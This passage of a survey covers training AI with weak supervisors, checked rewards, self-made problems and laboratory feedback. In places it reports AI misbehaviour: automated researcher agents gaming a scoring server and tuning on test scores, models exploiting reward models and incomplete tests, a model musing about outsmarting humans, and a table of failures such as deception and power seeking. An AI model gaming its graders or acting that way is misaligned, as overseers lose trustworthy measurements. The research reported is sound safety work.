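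People might instead label only the questions they find easy and hope the student can also answer the hard ones. In chess, training on correct solutions to easy puzzles raised average accuracy but did not improve accuracy on the hardest puzzles.

Burns and colleagues also did not train another model against the students' predicted preferences, which is the step that causes overoptimisation. They measured how accurate the predictions were, but a student with a high PGR might still be easy to exploit. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports improvements from a different approach, asking a weak model for critiques instead of labels.

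### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents tried to find better ways of training a student with a weak teacher. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, much like the reward-modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

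Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and could propose ideas, write code, train models and share findings on a forum. They could not see the correct labels, but a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

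The agents did best with little direction. Giving each agent a different, vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, kept them from converging on the same few ideas. Without different starting points, they still reached almost three times the human score. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

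One method, which scored 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. Suppose the student, before any training, gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred, while the teacher chooses B. If teachers are right about 60% of the time on pairs like this, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32 and B a weight of 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12. Normalizing these weights gives A a probability of 73%, so the corrected label is A. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new predictions then help correct them again.

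Much of the information in these labels comes from the student. The study explicitly allowed this, so a high PGR shows that the methods could bring out what the student knew, but not necessarily that the teacher supervised it well.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents started with code for those methods and could invent others. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they chose methods partly by their scores on the test data, which makes 0.97 somewhat optimistic. They also found ways to game the scoring that the researchers had not anticipated.

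Tests on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for the two leading methods on checking mathematical answers and computer code, with their settings retuned but the methods otherwise unchanged.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | not stated | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

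The second method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code. The best method still reached 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline.

The agents' label-correcting method did not transfer to a large commercial model. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the model gained 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78. The untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they drew out its knowledge badly, because they asked it only to choose between A and B and did not let it reason. They made only one attempt with one method, so they could not establish whether this explanation is right.

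### Agents that reduce misbehaviour

Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could train models to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways. There was no weak teacher. The agents searched for training methods that improved the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, for each kind of misbehaviour.

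Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted the code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. Each approved method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program then scored the result and disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

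The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives √(0.8 · 0.2), or 40%. If an agent made no progress on one of the benchmarks, its score would be zero, so it could not succeed by improving only the other. The figures below come from the version on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

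| Failure | What the model did wrong | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a proxy instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Stated things it represented as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in data it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answered harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Let someone's demographic group affect its answers | 60% |
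| Privacy violation | Revealed or misused personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced misbehaviour in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so using several different ones seems to have mattered.

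Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the distance on average over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the agents' best method scored only 20% higher than the best human proposal. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting the agents from human ideas made no measurable difference.

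A final experiment is relevant to recursive self-improvement because a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The comparison probably favours Sonnet 5, because it optimised the Petri score directly, and the test covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements in any of their experiments would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

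A weaker system can evidently improve a stronger one without being able to label its answers correctly, as long as it has a good enough test. The agents had no such test for failures that nobody had learned to measure. They could also try many ideas because each training run took only half an hour. Failures that appear only after days of work would take far longer to study, and Chen and colleagues expect that progress on them may lag behind progress in capabilities.

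## Rewards from proof checkers, tests and self-made problems

Mathematics and programming have many tests that are quick enough for this kind of trial and error. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code on test cases, or check every step of a formal proof. Researchers call training on such results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to read the answers, and an answer doesn't score higher for being long or sounding confident. People usually still supply the problems and the answer keys or tests.

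### Training on checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a pretrained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, in case human ways of reasoning held the model back. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded an answer if its final result matched the key or its code passed the tests, and gave a further reward for using the required format.

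The training algorithm was GRPO, which the J1 judge also used. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes a group of four answers to a question and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right answers out of four, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

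During 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human contestants. The answers grew much longer, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps without being shown how. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalize.

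DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models exploit them during large-scale training. It still needed one to train the released model, DeepSeek-R1, for general helpfulness, and built it from 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model. The company used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

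### Incomplete tests

A checker that compares final answers exactly can still miss errors in the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through faulty logic or errors that cancel out. Many mathematical tasks also require a proof and have no final number to compare.

Test suites for code have a similar gap. Suppose a program should find the median of a list but returns the middle item instead. It passes every test in which the list is already sorted. More tests would catch this mistake, but no finite set covers every possible input. A missed bug does more harm in training than in ordinary software development, because the model is rewarded for it and writes more programs like it. Hidden tests and randomly generated inputs make such shortcuts harder to learn, though they only check what somebody thought to specify.

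### New abilities, or the same ones more often

In theory, reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers that the model could already write, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash*). Researchers disagree about whether training can reach solutions so rare that the model would practically never produce them.

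Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning doesn't extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

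Allowing a very large number of attempts can make a base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would have a more than 99.9% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues used fewer attempts and read some of the solutions. Of 25 very hard questions that the base model solved, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. After training, a small model solved 29 school-level problems that it had previously got wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

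The algorithm explains much of this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, and those groups have no effect on training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its abilities.

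One reply, the ProRL project, was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, using several measures to keep its answers varied. Its developers reported progress on puzzles that the base model handled poorly. Wu and colleagues then compared ProRL with the base model question by question, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. The first version kept a real lead on a few other kinds of puzzle.

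Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give a clearer example of a model gaining a new ability. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed. Progress soon stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test, but the model was now close enough to occasional success for the pass-or-fail reward to work. After the researchers switched to that reward, the model still passed less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved to nearly 100%. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, what models learned carried over to harder versions and new combinations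 of familiar tasks, but much less well to problems that needed a different approach.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit (with 8 becoming 1). The models then had to carry out sequences of two to four steps that used both operations. Every model in the table could perform each operation separately without error.

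| Model and preparation | Solved in one attempt, before → after reinforcement learning | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, single operations only | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 examples of sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 examples of sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

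Gemma did as poorly as Qwen on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and training could build on those successes. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at combining steps to longer problems only when earlier examples had introduced that skill. These are toy tasks, and other researchers have seen models learn to combine skills without such examples, perhaps because those models also had rare successes to learn from.

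Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can also give it abilities that are new in practice. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step solution 0.1% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 95% raises that to 60%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes roughly this argument for new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that became active only later in training and interprets them as new reasoning behaviours. These features are weaker evidence of new abilities, since a model can develop a new feature for problems it could already sometimes solve.

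Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary training on checked answers mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that training can go further when partial credit, easier problems or a few examples help the model reach its first successes. Cai and colleagues used short lessons from a teacher model on problems near the limit of the student's ability. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary training. Some of that gain came from the teacher's knowledge.

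### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program, the kernel, checks that a proof follows from the axioms, so a lucky answer without a valid proof does not pass. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean.

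AlphaProof builds a proof from commands called tactics. For example, in a proof that for every number n there is a larger prime, one tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The remaining goal is to show that p is larger than n. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

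A prover needs many different problems to train on, unlike a Go program, which can start every game from the same empty board. People have written relatively few problems in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, its translation was correct 60% of the time. The mistakes did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

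AlphaProof searches through sequences of tactics much as AlphaZero searches through moves, but some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. If one part needs three more steps and another needs seven, AlphaProof values the position at seven steps and concentrates on the harder part. The system more often picks problems it has solved in some recent attempts but not all, and it allows more search after failed attempts. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts and from some of the human-written proofs.

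Even this checker needed safeguards. To work on one goal at a time, the software temporarily marks the others as solved with a placeholder axiom that could "prove" anything, so a separate final check confirms that the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

AlphaProof trains again on each of the hardest problems. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof practises on them until it can prove the original. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips.

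| Method | Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems (university level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and their combined score was one point below the gold-medal threshold. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then took two to three days on each solution, far longer than contestants get.

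### A learned verifier for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao and colleagues trained a language model to check them instead. Experts first scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, its reward is

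1 − |s′ − s|

With this reward alone, a verifier could correctly score a flawed proof 0 but invent the reason. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality rating of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its proof scores less accurate. Those quality ratings also came from the meta-verifier, so they are not independent evidence that the reports improved.

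The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Apart from a check on format, its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its own mistakes. Without this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

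As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier has to improve too. The team has the verifier read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported problem is real. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported problem is confirmed, the label is 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts, then trains the verifier on the new labels.

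This works because repeated reading finds flaws that a single reading misses. If the verifier detects a flaw in one reading out of ten, 32 readings have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Checking a stated objection is also easier than finding one. The automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and they agreed well with experts in spot checks. But if the verifier never detects a flaw in a proof, the proof gets a label of 1, which trains the verifier to keep accepting that flaw. The prover may well miss the same flaw, since each round's prover starts as a copy of the verifier.

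Human experts graded the final contest proofs, so those results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The comparison is loose, because the system worked on 64 candidate proofs at a time, checked each one 64 times and revised them over up to 16 rounds. Still, a learned verifier evidently helped to train a model that outscored every human entrant in a contest, though experts could still grade its proofs.

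### Problems that models set themselves

All these systems started with problems people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single language model to both propose and solve coding tasks.

| Type of task | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that produces it |
| Induction | Examples of inputs and outputs, with a description | The program |

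A code runner executes each proposed program to confirm that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. It then checks the solver's answer the same way. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so it gets 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight and nothing if the solver succeeds every time. The highest rewards therefore go to tasks that are hard but still possible, which avoids the groups of all-wrong answers that stall ordinary training.

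The Absolute Zero method reached leading scores for its time in coding and mathematics without a set of human-written training problems, although the model had learned from human text in pretraining. The code runner checked only results, not reasoning. In one run, a Llama model wrote about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the researchers listed safety as an open problem. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Absolute Zero*, a commenter questions how much a large supply of new problems adds. The commenter cites work in which repeating one or two problems for up to 2,000 steps gave results close to training on thousands, which might happen if training mostly draws out skills the model already has.

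*R-Zero* (2025) extends self-made problems to mathematics questions that no code runner checks. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each several times, and the majority answer serves as the label. The question-writer is rewarded most when about half the answers agree with the majority, because an even split gives the strongest training signal. But the majority answer is also least reliable on those questions. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. GPT-4o probably made more mistakes on the harder questions too, so the true decline may have been smaller.

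More recent methods take their answers from outside text. In *SPICE* (2025), a model writes a question that a document answers, then tries to answer it without seeing the document. The document may contain information the model lacks when answering, and it makes the reference answer depend less on the model's own judgment. Documents also supply new subjects, which may help with what Yang and colleagues call curriculum collapse, when self-made tasks stop being varied or useful. The reference answers can only be as reliable as the documents and the model's reading of them.

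### Confirming new results

Proof-writing systems improved quickly after AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam and reports that AI systems had written Lean versions of solutions to previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A proof checker can confirm a solution to an open problem without a known answer to compare it with, because it needs only the axioms and the proof. AlphaProof used Lean both to check proofs and to train the model that finds them. But a Lean proof of a new theorem doesn't show that a model learned to find it from Lean's feedback. The model might have learned from checked answers, learned verifiers or human mathematics, with Lean used only to check the final proof.

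A proof checker also doesn't verify that the formal statement is the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtracting 1 from the natural number 0 gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem during training, but a proof of the wrong statement doesn't settle the intended conjecture. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

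A proof checker also cannot determine which theorems are worth proving. It accepts any valid proof, whether of a trivial identity or a long-standing problem. People chose the contest problems and the Erdős problems, and Hubert and colleagues describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open question. They also note that contest problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematics has to keep adding new ones.

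## AI feedback in the experimental sciences

A proof checker can confirm a new theorem without evidence from the world, but finding out whether a drug kills leukaemia cells requires an experiment. Experts can judge beforehand whether a hypothesis is plausible, but they may reject an original one because it contradicts what they already believe. Developers have therefore looked for feedback in computer simulations, laboratory results, findings that a model hasn't seen, and assessments of research plans. They have used some of this feedback to train models and some only to select among a model's outputs. Selection can produce a good hypothesis, but it doesn't make the model better at the next problem.

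### Simulators and learned predictors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can attach to. A structure predictor estimates the shape from the amino acid sequence, and some predictors also estimate how two proteins fit together. This takes little time on a graphics processor, so a team can screen thousands of designs before making any of them. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that OpenAI published a study in November 2026 in which its GPT-6 models designed proteins and the predictors Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 were used to screen the candidates (*OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型*, 2026).

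A learned predictor is a model fitted to earlier experiments, and it can be wrong about designs unlike those it learned from. Even when a predictor is very accurate, most of the designs it accepts may fail. Suppose one design in 1,000 attaches to its target, and the predictor accepts 90% of these and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 designs, it accepts 90 that work and 999 that don't, so about 8% of the accepted designs work. That is about 80 times better than choosing at random. But a model trained to produce designs this predictor accepts could reach 100% acceptance while only about 8% of its designs worked. The share that work could be even lower if designs the predictor wrongly accepts are easier to find than designs that work.

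Benchmarks that score proteins by calculation have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions of GPT-4b micro, an earlier protein model, trained on more data, made predictable gains on such benchmarks. But OpenAI calls these evaluations "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether the gains carry over to real use.

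No simulator exists for most research. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, point out that successes such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, came from specific tasks with a well-defined objective. They consider accurate simulators infeasible in areas such as medicine. Training a model there by real trial and error would waste resources and raise ethical problems, especially early on, when many of its plans would be bad.

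### Results from the laboratory

An experiment measures a physical sample, and the result can contradict both the experts and the predictor. In OpenAI's recent protein study, for example, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to them. For one target, the model first proposed how the small protein might interact with it, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. Specialised models then supplied the full sequences and helped choose which designs to make, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

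The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), counts 18 successes for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

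In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) still bound, as did 179 (66%) of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies. These rates are much higher partly because the model started from proteins that already worked.

The computed results look better for OpenAI's models than the laboratory results do. In MotifBench, a computed test of building a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements for both structural accuracy and overall shape, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The internal model's designs for that test have not yet been confirmed experimentally. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. In the laboratory, GPT-6.2's 10.9% is also below the 19% that RFdiffusion's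 developers originally reported, though the comparison is loose because the two figures come from separate experiments.

Laboratory measurements also have errors. Suppose that 16 of 320 protein designs truly bind, and that the test detects 90% of these but also reports binding for 2% of the rest. It will report about 14 real successes and six false ones. Repeating the test on those 20 designs would remove nearly all the false ones if they were random errors, but not if they were proteins that stick to almost anything, since these would pass every time. A model trained on this test could learn to make sticky proteins, which would be reward hacking even though the reward comes from a real experiment. Testing each design against other proteins would help, at extra cost. As oaoage notes, binding is only one step, and specificity, stability, biological activity and safety all need later tests.

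OpenAI used these experiments to evaluate GPT-6.2, whereas the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used experimental records to train a model. *BioReason-Pro* describes a system that produces a step-by-step explanation of what a protein probably does and where in the cell it works. Its language model is Qwen3, and a separate protein model supplies information about the sequence. After supervised fine-tuning, the team applied reinforcement learning using proteins whose functions laboratories had already established. The explanations became shorter and more accurate, which the Arc Institute calls unexpected.

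Laboratory evidence has changed a language model's weights, but in this case the evidence already existed. Old records are as quick to use as an answer key, but they are incomplete, so a model can lose reward for naming a real function that nobody has tested yet.

### A week in the laboratory and an hour with a proof checker

New experiments provide feedback much more slowly than formal proof checks. Suppose a laboratory tests 322 designs a week and about 10.9% succeed, the rate in OpenAI's study. Suppose the same share of formal proofs succeed, and 1,000 processors check them at ten seconds each, or about 60 million a week. In both cases, GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, which happens about 40% of the time with groups of eight (0.891^8).

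| | Laboratory, one week | Proof checker, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs tested | 322 | 360,000 |
| Successes | 35 | about 39,000 |
| Groups of eight | 40 | 45,000 |
| Groups with at least one success | about 24 | about 27,000 |

At this rate, the laboratory would need more than 21 years to produce as many labels as the checker does in an hour. The problem is worse for a hard target such as TrkA, which had only one success. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, 88% of TrkA's groups would contain no successful designs.

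Laboratories can narrow the difference in volume with pooled methods, which test thousands of proteins at once for a simple property such as binding. The delay is harder to remove. Reinforcement learning usually alternates between collecting results and updating the model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, which would take 200 years at one laboratory round a week. Any practical version has to learn much more from each round, or use experiments mainly to correct a fast predictor. Finding out whether a drug helps patients also takes far longer than a binding test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use clinical trials, which take years, as an example of such a bottleneck, and ask how institutions could make drug testing faster.

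### Findings that the model has not seen

A grader can check a model's predictions against experiments that others have already done, if the results are unpublished or appeared after the model's training data ends. The model receives the question and predicts the result, and the grader compares the prediction with the actual finding.

The best-known case comes from Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents that Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A research group had discovered how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs get into many species of bacteria. Before publishing the explanation, the group asked Co-Scientist for one. The system proposed that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so reach a wider range of hosts. This matched the group's unpublished experiments.

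The result is impressive, but it comes from one question, chosen by scientists who knew that it had an interesting answer, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would be right. The question was also used to test the model, not to train it.

Developers could use such findings for training by having a model give a probability p that an experiment will succeed. One suitable reward is

1 − (p − z)²

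where z is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 after a success and 0.36 after a failure. If the true chance is 80%, that forecast earns 0.84 on average, compared with 0.80 for claiming certainty, so the model does best by reporting its real confidence.

Unlike experts' opinions, hidden findings can show that a judge is better than the experts. They are inexpensive to use once someone has published them. But the supply is limited, and each finding stops being hidden once it enters the training data. Earlier papers may also reveal part of the answer. Journals tend to publish successes, so a model trained on published findings could learn to predict that most experiments will work.

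### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist judges ideas on a large scale before anyone tests them, which takes fewer resources than running experiments. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them with the help of web searches, and a third runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses in simulated scientific debates and gives each an Elo rating. Other agents rewrite promising hypotheses and summarise why hypotheses won or lost, and that summary guides the next round. This process improves the hypotheses without changing the underlying Gemini model.

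Across 203 research goals, ratings rose as Co-Scientist spent more time on each goal, with no sign of levelling off. Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult goals and their own best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' guesses and the outputs of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, although some of those models came fairly close with much less computing.

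This does not establish that the hypotheses were better than the experts' own, because the judge was Co-Scientist's rating system. A higher rating shows only that the judge preferred the hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents usually amount to one model grading another. Gottweis and colleagues reduced some of the obvious errors by using web searches, which helped keep out hypotheses that seemed original but were implausible, and by having the judge work through a debate, which made it less sensitive to the order in which the two hypotheses appeared.

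Human experts independently assessed AI systems' answers to 11 open biomedical problems without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred Co-Scientist to the other systems and rated its hypotheses highest for novelty and impact. This is better evidence than the Elo ratings, but the sample is small and experts' ratings of impact are still predictions.

The team then tested selected ideas in the laboratory. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, experts reviewed the suggestions, and some of the drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells in vitro (outside the body) at concentrations that patients could receive. In separate work on liver scarring, proposed treatment targets showed promising effects in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes only that, with expert guidance,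 the system produced candidates that gained support in vitro. These results don't show that the drugs help patients or that the tournament reliably ranks the best ideas first. Checking the ranking would require testing low-ranked hypotheses as well.

*Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes the hypotheses as mostly straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. It also covers a second system, from the non-profit FutureHouse, that can evaluate data from some kinds of experiment. A system that can analyze its own results can use them to revise its next hypothesis, again without any change to its weights.

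### Rubrics taken from papers

Goel and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans, taking both the problems and the marking criteria from published papers. For each paper, one language model described the research problem and wrote 15 things a good plan must include. A second model reduced these to ten. For example, one problem was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and one criterion was that the method must work without manual editing.

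A frozen copy of the original Qwen model did the marking. It could see the criteria, but the model writing the plan could not, so the marker had the easier job. It also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost. A criterion counted only if the plan broke none of them. The reward was

(criteria met / total criteria) − penalty

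where the penalty was 1 if the final plan exceeded 750 words or ignored the required format, and 0 otherwise. Without the word limit, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan can touch on more criteria.

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair, at 45 minutes per assessment, for a total of 225 hours. At the same speed, marking eight plans for each of the 6,872 machine-learning training goals would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, so the time needed for expert judgment is an obstacle.

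| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
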